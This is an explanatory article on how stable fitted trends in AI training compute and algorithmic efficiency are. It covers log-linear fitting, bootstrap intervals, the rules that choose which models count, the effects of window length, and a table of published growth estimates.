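# How Stable Are Fitted Growth Trends in AI Training Compute and Algorithmic Efficiency?

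## What a fitted trend is and what it means for one to be stable

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on two growth rates. One is how fast developers increase the computation used to train their largest models. The other is how fast better methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers estimate both in much the same way. They collect models with known release dates, plot them on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line, which forecasters then extend. How much to trust the extended line depends a good deal on whether slightly different data would have produced the same slope.

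Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950.

### The two quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Chips in real training runs fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills in its database, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, one V100 performs about 3 × 10^18 operations a day. OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 of those chip-days, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest run that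 Epoch AI lists among its key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 60,000 times more.

Developers often don't publish the inputs to this calculation, so many points on the chart are estimates. Nine times in ten, an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4, one of the most important models in the record, is labeled "speculative".

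Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The NanoGPT speedrun, a hobbyists' contest, is a clean small example. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (OpenAI's model family of 2019) until its prediction error on a fixed body of text drops to a set value, and the fastest run on eight H100 chips holds the record. The chips, the data and the target stay the same, so a new record has to come from better methods. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calculates from these records that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

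Most comparisons are less clean than that. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the contest started from, estimates in a note quoted by Willison (2026) that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, over 168 hours, and that he can now beat its score in three hours for about $73. He calls this a 600-fold fall, or 2.5× a year, but part of it comes from cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024, and dividing that out leaves a fall of about 60-fold, or 1.8× a year. That remainder still includes some gain from running chips closer to full speed.

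Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency also tend to include gains from better training data, so Anson Ho (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### From a scatter of models to a slope

Plotted on an ordinary scale, nearly every model before the last couple of years lies flat along the bottom of the chart. On a logarithmic scale each step up the axis is a factor of ten, and steady multiplication turns into a straight line. The usual model is therefore log-linear:

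log10(y) = a + b·t

Here y is the quantity of interest, such as training compute, and t is time in years from a starting date. The constant a is the logarithm of the trend's level at that date, and b is the slope. An ordinary least-squares fit picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Because those distances are logarithmic, a model with twice the compute that the trend line gives for its date is equally far from the line in 2012 and in 2026.

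The slope b is in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. People also quote it as a yearly multiple, 10^b, or as a doubling time in years, log10(2)/b, which is about 0.301/b. For growth of 5× a year, b is log10(5), or about 0.70, so the doubling time is 0.301/0.70, or about 0.43 years (5.2 months).

| Multiple per year | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) | Total growth after five years |
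|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12.0 | 32× |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 | 243× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 | 1,024× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 | 3,125× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 | 100,000× |
| 50× | 1.70 | 2.1 | about 310 million× |

For efficiency, y is usually the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, so the line falls, b is negative, and the doubling time becomes a halving time. Some papers give the rate in natural-logarithm units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, and restates it as "a rate of 0.99 per year" (0.693 divided by 0.7 years). In the units of the table, that is 2.7× a year, or 0.43 OOM. A reader who mistook 0.99 for orders of magnitude would get nearly 10× a year, and could easily miss the mistake because some people defend a figure of 10×.

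Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If developers train with 5 times the compute and need only a third as much for any given result, effective compute has grown 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the slopes of the two trends add. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this method to estimate growth of about 10× a year, which it calls conservative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also counts improvements made after the main training run and gets more than 30×. This multiplication assumes that an innovation saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to evidence that it doesn't.

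### How much error a slope carries

AI models scatter widely around any fitted line, so a slightly different set of them would have given a slightly different slope. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range for the slope. If the statistical model is right and we repeated the sampling many times, a 90 per cent interval recalculated for each sample would contain the true slope about nine times in ten.

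A prediction interval is a range for something not yet observed, such as the compute of a leading model two years from now. It is wider than a confidence interval because it covers both the uncertainty in the fitted line and the scatter of individual models around it. More data can in principle shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than the scatter, because the next model can still land well above or below the trend, however well the trend is known. Forecasts that put a confidence band around an extended line and present it as the range for the next big model understate the uncertainty.

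Researchers in this field mostly get their confidence intervals from the bootstrap. A computer draws 300 models at random from a list of, say, 300, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some models appear two or three times and others not at all. It then fits the line to this resampled list and records the slope. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) repeated this 1,000 times when comparing trend models in the Epoch AI study *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. The middle 90 per cent of the slopes form the interval. The method is appealing because it needs few assumptions about the shape of the scatter, but it can't correct for a badly chosen list, because every resample is drawn from that list.

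### When a slope counts as stable

A fitted trend is stable if its slope stays the same, within its error, when we move the window, the span of dates included in the fit. For example, we can fit the trend to data from 2012 to 2018, then to data from 2018 to 2024, and compare the slopes. We have to allow for error because two estimated slopes never match exactly. But with few enough models, the error intervals become so wide that almost any two slopes agree, so a finding of stability is informative only if the data could have shown a change.

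A tight fit over the whole record doesn't show that a trend is stable either. Sevilla and Roldán fitted one line to frontier models (those among the ten largest by training compute when released) from 2010 to May 2024. They estimated growth of 5.3× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.9× to 5.7×, but that narrow interval depends on the assumption of a single line. When they let the slope change once and left out two game-playing systems with unusually large compute, they estimated growth after 2018 at 4.2× a year, with an interval of 3.6× to 4.9×.

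When a fitted slope changes with the window, the cause may be sampling noise, and for short windows it often is. For notable models (a broader group that includes highly cited, record-setting, historically important and widely used systems), Sevilla and Roldán found growth of 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024. For the period after February 2022, they found 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. They take this as a sign that the trend has held. But the interval is also consistent with growth having slowed to 1.5× a year or risen to 11.8×, so the estimate is weak evidence of stability.

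Single-year windows are even less stable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the median training compute of notable models year by year and finds growth of 48× from 2023 to 2024, then 1.35× from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributes the 48× to the arrival of large language models and uses only the 1.35× in its comparison with other growth rates. Growth over the two years averages about 8× a year, so a forecaster could take 48×, 8× or 1.35× as the annual rate from the same three-row table.

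Some of that swing probably comes from a change in which models were included, and a changed sample can change a slope even when nothing in the world has changed. An earlier paper by Epoch AI's researchers counted a model as large-scale if its compute was far enough above the average for its two-year period. Sevilla and Roldán applied that older rule to their newer data and got 3.7× a year, compared with 5.3× under the top-ten rule, for the same dates and from the same database. Similarly, two of Epoch AI's headline figures, 4.4× a year for AI models since 2010 and 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, don't show that growth has sped up, because both the sample and the time window differ.

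A fitted trend can also change because developers really have sped up or slowed down, which is the case forecasters care about. Statisticians call the date of such a change a break. The line can bend but stay connected, which is called a kink, or it can jump to a new level. Sales of AI chips seem to show a break. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the earlier surge to the rush to build capacity after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. An identifiable cause makes a break more believable, but it is also easy to find a cause for a bend that is only noise.

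Changing one thing at a time helps tell these cases apart. If the slope shifts when only the rule for choosing models changes, the choice of sample is the cause. If only the time window changes and the slope shifts by more than the scatter would produce, a change in the pace of growth is the more likely explanation. Published comparisons often change both the rule and the window, partly because definitions improve between papers.

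### What a small difference does after five years

The difference between 4× and 5× annual growth matters because the error compounds. After five years, 4× growth multiplies compute by 1,024 and 5× growth by 3,125, so the forecasts differ by a factor of about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the faster rate to project that leading models could be trained with roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030. The error in timing is tolerable, since the slower trend reaches the same level about ten months later.

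Credible estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3× a year to 10× or more. Over five years, 3× annual growth multiplies efficiency by 243, while 10× growth multiplies it by 100,000, about 400 times as much. At 3× a year, reaching that 100,000-fold gain would take another five and a half years.

The gap also affects estimates of past growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts with the roughly 10,000-fold rise in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and multiplies it by four years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, a factor of about 80, which gives about 800,000-fold growth in effective compute. At 10× a year, the growth would be 100 million-fold. The models' capabilities are the same in both cases, so the choice of slope changes the estimate of how much effective compute the improvement took.

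### The figures in current use

The standard figure for growth in training compute is 5× a year. Epoch AI gives it in the November 2026 dashboard for frontier language models since 2020, where "frontier" means the top five by compute. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4× to 6×.

Efficiency has no comparable standard. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) took 3× a year from an earlier version of the same dashboard, but the November edition shows no efficiency rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60×. Ho reviewed the literature in February 2026, and his best guess was around 10× a year once all training is counted, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. He adds that his answer might change from day to day. His range is a credible interval, which reflects what he believes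 after allowing for bad data and doubtful methods, whereas Epoch AI's 4× to 6× describes the error of a fitted growth rate. The two ranges are not directly comparable, and the compute range would widen if it also allowed for other samples and windows.

Ho has reservations about his own central figure of 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, and suspects that better data and the growth in training scale account for much of the gain. Still, it is hard to explain away how much wider Ho's range is than the compute range. If each rate held for five years, the results at the two ends of the compute range would differ by a factor of about 8, and those at the ends of Ho's range by a factor of nearly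 10 million.

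## Choosing which models count when fitting training compute

The fitted growth rate depends on which models are included. For the largest models, it is 3.7× a year under one inclusion rule and 5.3× under another, so a forecaster has to decide which models count before comparing time windows. The full comparison in Epoch AI's 2024 study, which covers 2010 to May 2024, also includes notable models.

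| Rule | A model counts if | Growth per year | 90% interval | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | it is highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | about 1,200× |
| Running top 10 | it is among the ten largest so far when released | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× | about 4,200× |
| Older "large-scale" rule | its compute is well above the average for its time | 3.7× | 3.4× to 4.0× | about 690× |

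The intervals for the top-ten rule and the older rule don't come near each other, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

### Why the rules disagree

Epoch AI's list of notable models mixes the largest models with small ones, many of them from universities, and the gap in training compute between the two has grown. The five models from 2010 differ by at most a factor of about 150. Those from 2023 differ by up to a factor of a billion, from PeptideBERT, a small biology model at 5 × 10^16 FLOP, to Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25. The range is wider partly because the list has many more models from 2023. Still, PeptideBERT used slightly less compute than the largest model of 2010. Small models like it make a line fitted to the whole group less steep.

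The top-ten rule counts a new model only if its training compute exceeds that of the tenth-largest model released so far. That threshold can only rise, so the rule excludes models like PeptideBERT, and the fitted line follows the upper edge of the scatter.

The older rule, from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for all models in the surrounding two-year period. For example, if the mean corresponds to 10^21 FLOP and the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the threshold is about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If adding a batch of tiny models lowers the mean to 10^20.5 and raises the standard deviation to 1.7, the threshold drops to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, even though the large models have not changed. Epoch AI replaced the rule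 partly because of this sensitivity to low-compute models.

The older rule also selects a share of the models rather than a fixed number. If the scatter is bell-shaped, a cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations selects roughly the top 22 per cent. As the database grows, that share includes models further below the leaders than a fixed ten would, which probably explains much of the drop from 5.3× to 3.7×. It is less clear why the older rule's estimate is lower even than the 4.1× for all notable models, since a widening spread should make the top fifth grow faster than the average. The two estimates' intervals overlap, so this smaller gap may be noise.

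Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by eye, then chose a threshold of 0.76 to match their picks. When they lowered the threshold to 0.54, the sample for 2016 to 2022 grew from 20 models to 32 and the doubling time rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months, a change well within the estimate's error.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) now uses "large-scale" differently, for any model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. A fixed threshold makes a poor sample for a trend because the fitted line starts among exceptional models and ends among average ones. Only one notable model from before 2020 meets this threshold, DeepMind's game-playing AlphaStar, whereas by 2024 ordinary language models do. *Historical Baseline*, an unreviewed re-analysis of data since 2018, estimates growth of 2.0× a year with the fixed threshold and 6.0× with the ten largest models of the preceding year.

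### One label, several lists

The criteria for counting a model as notable have changed. In 2024 a model qualified if its paper had more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now requires more than 5,000, but it also admits models that cost over $1 million to train or at least 1 per cent as much as the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Selecting models by cost is close to selecting them by compute, the quantity under study. Few if any developers spent a million dollars on a training run in the early 2010s, so the cost criterion adds mainly recent, expensive models and makes the fitted trend steeper.

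Nobody has published the size of that tilt. A later Epoch AI fit to 428 notable models gives 4.7× a year in its results table and 4.4× in its headline. Both are above the 4.1× from the 2024 fit, but the later fit also covers more recent models, so the rise could come from either change.

Gaps in coverage can change the slope of a fitted trend if they are uneven over time. Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding less-cited models evenly across the years would shift the level of the line without changing its slope. But coverage is uneven. Epoch AI counts 131 language models for 2010 to 2018 and 1,801 since. It also aims to add prominent releases within days, while lesser ones can take months, so the newest part of any download overrepresents large models.

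Another problem is that a base model and its derivatives can take up several places in a ranking by compute, because Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total for anything built on it. Google's PaLM of April 2022 therefore appears four times at nearly the same compute, as PaLM itself and as three further-trained versions (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM). When Meta released LLaMA-65B in February 2023, all four were in the top ten on the list of notable models, and LLaMA-65B came eleventh. For a later study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI dropped fine-tuned models before ranking the rest.

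### What the check on N shows

The choice of N = 10 is arbitrary, so Epoch AI refitted the trend for every N from 5 to 20. The slopes differ little, ranging from 5.15× a year (N = 11) to 5.44× (N = 17), and each has an interval of roughly ±0.5.

The sixteen estimates agree, but they are weaker evidence than sixteen independent estimates would be. Every model in the top five is also in the top twenty, and all the fits use the same period and the same compute estimates, so an error in the figure for GPT-4 affects every fit. The check also varies only N, the number of top models included. Moving N from 5 to 20 changes five-year growth by a factor of 1.3, whereas switching from the top-ten rule to the older rule changes it by a factor of 6. The published table doesn't include values of N below 5. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting only record-setting models, because a few unusually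 expensive projects dominate such a trend (DeepMind's AlphaGo systems are the standard example).

### Single companies and hand-picked lists

Epoch AI also fitted trends for three developers, using models that were at some point among each company's ten largest. Compute grew 5.3× a year at OpenAI from August 2017 (interval 2.5× to 10.2×), 4.9× at Google DeepMind from July 2012 (3.8× to 6.1×) and 7.1× at Meta from July 2015 (4.8× to 10.1×), all measured up to May 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the companies have grown their compute roughly in line with the field. The estimates are consistent with that, but OpenAI's interval is also consistent with growth at half the field's rate or nearly twice it.

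Narrowing the sample to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives growth of 10.9× a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.0× to 62.6×. Compute rose about 100-fold in the eight months between GPT-1 and GPT-2, but only about 70-fold in the almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the slope depends heavily on the first point. A line through GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the figures in Epoch AI's later list, rises about 12× a year, or about 7× without GPT-1. The interval is so wide because a bootstrap of five models omits any given one in about a third of the resamples. Many people picture a chart of the GPT series when they think of compute growth, but Epoch AI doesn't recommend the figure.

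Choosing models by hand can also lower the fitted growth rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits growth of 3.51× a year to twelve hand-picked frontier models and warns that the result is fragile, because Google's BERT-Large (2018) lies far below the rest. On Epoch AI's list, thirteen earlier models had used more compute than BERT-Large, so a top-ten rule would have excluded it.

### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

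The iGPT-L calculation multiplied chip time by peak speed and utilization. If a developer publishes the size of the model and its training data instead, one can count the operations. Each parameter needs about two operations per token (a word or piece of a word) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

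The original Transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in total. The shortcut of counting six FLOP per parameter per token gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. The shortcut overestimates mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in word lookup tables, which take almost no arithmetic to use. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method, which usually requires guessing how much of the hardware's capacity was used.

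For some closed models, neither method works. Epoch AI then fits curves of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute it knows, and uses them to estimate the closed model's compute from its scores. These estimates cannot be used to measure algorithmic efficiency, because they already depend on an assumed relation between compute and performance.

Estimates for individual models can be very inaccurate. In earlier work that Sevilla and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3's estimated training compute was only 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's. In Epoch AI's later list, the ratio is nearly 500.

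### Random errors and errors that drift

If the error in a compute estimate is unrelated to the model's release date, it adds scatter around the fitted line. The slope is still right on average, but its confidence interval widens. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such errors by multiplying each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 in every bootstrap round.

Such errors matter more in the frontier sample. Judging by the cross-validation error in Epoch AI's 2024 study, notable models typically lie about 1.8 orders of magnitude from their trend line. If every estimate were only rated "likely" (within a factor of 10), measurement error would account for about a tenth of the variance around that line. Top-ten models lie much closer to their line, so the same errors would account for about half.

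Errors that change over time bias the slope. If the estimates drift upward by d orders of magnitude a year, the fitted slope is b + d, where b is the true slope. For example, if estimates are correct in 2014 but three times too high by 2024, the drift is log10(3)/10, or 0.048 orders of magnitude a year, and true growth of 4.5× a year appears as 5.0×. If the same error builds up over only three years, it appears as 6.5×. Adding more models with the same drift doesn't remove this bias, and the bootstrap interval doesn't account for it.

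Utilization is one possible source of drift in compute estimates. Epoch AI has utilization figures for only 22 of its frontier models since 2018, and among those utilization rises about 1.1× a year (interval 1.0× to 1.2×). At that rate, an analyst who assumed constant utilization would estimate growth of about 4.5× a year when the true figure was 5×. Benchmark-based estimates can drift the other way, because newer models need less compute for a given score, so a curve fitted to older models overstates their compute. Epoch AI limits this problem by fitting to models of similar efficiency. For its notable-model trend, it assumes that its estimates are unbiased.

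### Missing compute and missing models

After the main run, developers train a model further on human feedback, worked problems and other tasks. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column, and whether a phase counts as fine-tuning depends partly on how the developer describes it. Epoch AI doesn't treat this later training consistently. It lists DeepSeek-R1, which is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, at about 18 per cent more compute than V3, but it lists Flan-PaLM at the same figure as PaLM.

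Leaving out post-training has little effect on the fitted slope if its share of total compute stays constant. If that share rose from 1 per cent to 50 per cent over three years, total compute would grow about 1.26 times as fast each year as the recorded compute, so measured growth of 4× a year would mean actual growth of about 5×. Experimental runs are also missing. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run because papers often don't report the others.

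The more serious gap is in the data on the largest models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no training-compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The gap is already visible in an Epoch AI list that runs to September 2025. GPT-5, released that August, is missing, and OpenAI's only entries for the month are two small open models. No model listed after xAI's Grok 4 in July ranks in the top ten by compute, and the largest of these later entries, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute. A trend fitted to the notable models on such a list would show growth slowing even if the compute of the largest undisclosed runs were still growing at 5× a year.

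## Estimating training-compute growth over different periods

After deciding which models to include, a forecaster has to choose which dates to fit. A subperiod estimate divides the record into separate periods, such as 2010 to 2017 and 2018 to 2024, and fits a line to each. A rolling estimate fits a line to a window of fixed length, then moves the window forward a few months and fits again, repeating until the end of the record. Subperiods are easier to interpret because each model is used in only one fit, but the results can depend on where the cuts fall. Rolling windows need no cuts, but because they overlap, a long series of slopes may contain only three or four separate estimates.

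### The procedure

1. Apply the inclusion rule to the whole record first. If a top-ten rule starts afresh in each window, the first ten models get in however small they are, and the line starts too low.
2. Choose the window length from the precision needed, using the formula in the next part. For frontier models, windows shorter than about four years say very little.
3. Move the window three to six months at a time. Smaller steps make the curve look smoother but add no information.
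4. Set a minimum number of models per window, and leave a gap in the plot where a window falls short. Epoch AI required ten models on each side when it fitted trends with a bend.
5. Fit the line, and get its interval from a bootstrap that resamples developers instead of single models.
6. Plot each slope and its interval against the midpoint of its window, with a logarithmic axis for the slope and the number of models underneath.

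For subperiods the steps are the same, except that the windows lie end to end.

Requiring at least ten models guards against absurd fits, but with ten frontier models spread over two years, the growth rate is still uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction.

The ordinary bootstrap treats every model as a separate draw, but one company's models share a budget, a stock of chips and often the same guesswork about undisclosed compute. Six models from OpenAI therefore carry less information than six from six companies. The bootstrap by developer allows for this by resampling developers and taking all the models of each one picked. This matters most when a company's models are released close together. If a newcomer with a very large budget releases four models in the last year of a window, together they steepen the fitted line, and resampling single models doesn't show how much the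 slope depends on that one company. When there are few developers, however, many resamples leave out any given developer, just as many leave out any given model in the fit to five GPT models, and the interval becomes unreliable. Sevilla and colleagues and Epoch AI resampled single models, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

### How precision depends on window length

The standard error of a slope measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true value over repeated samples. For a straight-line fit it is

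SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here s is the scatter (the standard deviation of the models around the line, in orders of magnitude), tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. Suppose developers release m models a year at an even pace. A window of W years then holds mW models. Evenly spaced dates have a variance of W²/12, so the sum under the root is about mW³/12, and

SE ≈ s·√12 / (√m · W^1.5)

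Doubling the length of the window divides the error in the estimated growth rate by 2.8, while doubling the number of models per year divides it by only 1.4. A longer window includes more models and also spreads them over more time, and both make the estimated slope more precise.

Consider a hypothetical dataset with eight models a year, true growth of 4.5× a year and a scatter of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The scatter is realistic because the cross-validation error in Epoch AI's 2024 study implies about 0.7 for frontier models, excluding the two AlphaGo outliers.

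| Window (years) | Models | Standard error (OOM per year) | 90% range of estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.03 | 4.1× to 5.0× |
| 6 | 48 | 0.06 | 3.6× to 5.6× |
| 4 | 32 | 0.11 | 3.0× to 6.8× |
| 3 | 24 | 0.16 | 2.4× to 8.4× |
| 2 | 16 | 0.30 | 1.4× to 14× |

With a one-year window, the estimate could range from an 80 per cent decline to growth of more than 100×. These ranges assume that the analyst knows the scatter. Estimating it from the same 16 models widens the two-year range slightly, to about 1.3–15×.

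The formula does reasonably well on real data. Epoch AI's later list has about 140 notable models from between February 2022 and May 2024, or roughly 60 a year. With the scatter of notable models at about 1.8 orders of magnitude, the formula gives a 90 per cent range of roughly 1.8× to 11× around an estimate of 4.4×. Epoch AI's published interval for those dates is 1.5× to 11.8×. An interval this wide is therefore about what to expect from such a short window, even with 140 models.

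Turning the formula around gives the window needed for a chosen precision. If h is the acceptable error on either side of the slope, in orders of magnitude a year at 90 per cent confidence, then

W = (1.645 · s · √12 / (h · √m))^(2/3)

Distinguishing 4× growth from 5× requires an h of about 0.05. In the hypothetical example, that takes a window of just over nine years, a large part of the deep-learning record. Placing growth between about 3.2× and 6.4× requires an h of only 0.15, so a window of four and a half years is enough.

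Detecting a change in growth rate is harder than measuring a single rate, because both fitted slopes carry error. For two separate windows of equal length and scatter, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either slope. With four-year windows in the invented case, growth would have to change by a factor of about 1.8, for example from 4.5× to 8×, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise at the 90 per cent level.

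### Which years a slope describes

Even without any noise, a fitted slope is not a plain average of growth over its window. Let u run from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at its end, and let g(u) be the growth rate at each point, in orders of magnitude a year. For evenly spaced models, the least-squares slope is the sum of (u − ½)·y over the window, divided by W times the sum of (u − ½)², where y is the logarithm of compute. The second sum, taken as an integral, is 1/12. Integrating the first by parts replaces y with its rate of change and leaves

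b = ∫ 6u(1 − u) · g(u) du

The weight 6u(1 − u) peaks at 1.5 in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends. The middle half of the window gets 69 per cent of the total weight, the last fifth 10 per cent and the last tenth just under 3 per cent.

Suppose compute grows 4× a year for nine years and then 10× in the tenth. A line fitted to all ten years gives growth of 4.1× a year, and one fitted to the last five gives 4.4×. Someone who looked only at these slopes would miss the acceleration. The slope depends on how much compute differs between models released before and after the average date, and the faster growth has raised compute only for the few released in the final year.

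A slope fitted over a four-year window that ends today mostly describes growth around two years ago, so each slope belongs at the midpoint of its window on the plot. A forecast that extends the latest slope relies on this older growth rate, which matters when choosing a window.

The weight always peaks at the average release date of the models in the window, so uneven release dates shift the peak away from the midpoint. For Epoch AI's notable models, the average is well after the midpoint, and roughly half of the 428 models on its list for 2010 to 2025 date from late 2021 or later. For a sample like that, the average date is a better place to plot the point than the midpoint.

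The weighting also explains how fitted growth over a whole period can be slower than in either part of it. Sevilla and colleagues split the record from September 2012 to February 2022 at the release of DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017. Growth was 9.5× a year before the split and 6.3× after it, but only 4.3× over the whole period. The first fitted line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a factor of 20 lower. Neither part's fit includes that drop, but the fit to the whole period has it close to the middle, where it affects the slope most. A sudden fall of J orders of magnitude lowers the slope by 6u(1 − u)·J/W, where W is the length of the period in years and u is the fraction of it before the fall. With their numbers, this gives growth of about 5× a year for the whole period, not far from the 4.3× they found. Uneven dates and rounding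 can account for the rest.

The drop probably reflects where the data was split more than a real fall in training compute. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, to which the paper's data assigned very large amounts of compute, came out just before the split and pulled up the end of the first line. Checking whether neighbouring lines roughly meet takes a minute and reveals problems like this.

### Why rolling estimates make waves

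A rolling plot nearly always shows smooth rises and falls, which invite explanations. Pure noise around a perfectly steady trend produces them too.

One reason is that the windows overlap. Four-year windows spaced a quarter apart share fifteen-sixteenths of their span with their neighbours, so neighbouring slopes can hardly differ. A record from 2010 to May 2024 yields about 42 such slopes, but has room for only three four-year windows that do not overlap.

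The other reason is that a single outlier first raises the estimated slope and then lowers it as the window moves past. In the invented case above, a model with 100 times the trend's compute raises the estimated growth from 4.5× to about 5.6× when it enters a four-year window at the late edge. Its effect shrinks to zero as it reaches the middle of the window. In the early half it lowers the estimate, to about 3.6× by the time it drops out, so one model makes growth appear fast and then slow over four years.

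For noise around a steady trend, the correlation between the slopes fitted to two windows of equal length is 1 − 3d + 2d³, where d is the gap between their start dates as a fraction of the window length. For four-year windows starting one quarter apart, the correlation is 0.81. It falls to zero when d is 0.37 and is most negative, at −0.41, when d is 0.71. A chance peak in the fitted slope therefore tends to be followed by a trough about 0.7 window lengths later, or about 2.8 years with a four-year window. If the time between peaks and troughs changes in proportion to the window length when the analyst switches to a three-year or six-year window, the pattern probably comes from the method.

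A good precaution is to simulate a few hundred datasets with constant growth and the same release dates and scatter as the real data, then run the same procedure on each. If the waves in the real plot are no bigger than those in the simulated plots, scatter around constant growth is enough to explain them. Formal tests for a break in the trend go further, because they also correct for choosing the most striking break date after searching the data.

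### Published estimates by period

The table lists the main published growth rates. The earliest source is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Sevilla and colleagues published the 2022 estimates, with 95 per cent intervals, and Epoch AI published the 2024 estimates, with 90 per cent intervals. The table expresses doubling times as yearly multiples.

| Published | Period | Models | Growth per year | Interval |
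|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2012 to 2017 | 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 11.5× | none given |
| 2022 | 1952 to 2010 | 19 milestone models | 1.5× | 1.3× to 1.6× |
| 2022 | 2010 to 2022 | 98 milestone models | 4.4× | 3.8× to 5.3× |
| 2022 | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 31 milestone models | 9.5× | 3.8× to 20× |
| 2022 | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 62 milestone models | 6.3× | 3.2× to 12× |
| 2022 | Sept 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2.3× | 1.6× to 3.0× |
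| 2024 | 2010 to June 2020 | notable | 3.2× | 2.7× to 3.8× |
| 2024 | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | notable | 4.4× | 1.5× to 11.8× |
| 2024 | 2010 to June 2020 | top 10 | 6.9× | 5.9× to 8.0× |
| 2024 | 2018 to May 2024 | top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| 2024 | June 2017 to May 2024 | notable language models | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| 2024 | mid-2020 to May 2024 | top 10 language models | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

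The change around 2010 is the most credible. Growth rose from about 1.5× a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, to more than 4×, and the intervals for the two rates are far apart. Sevilla and colleagues also found little difference between starting the second period in 2010 and starting it in 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet made deep learning famous. The doubling time is 5.6 months with one start date and 5.7 with the other.

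The estimates after 2012 disagree far more, and much of the disagreement goes back to a few game-playing systems.

OpenAI's post claims that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An earlier wording, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months. The difference matters little, since it amounts to a factor of 1.4 after five years. OpenAI's sample ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the post reports a rise of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI selected results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough for an estimate. It aimed to estimate each figure to within a factor of 2 to 3.

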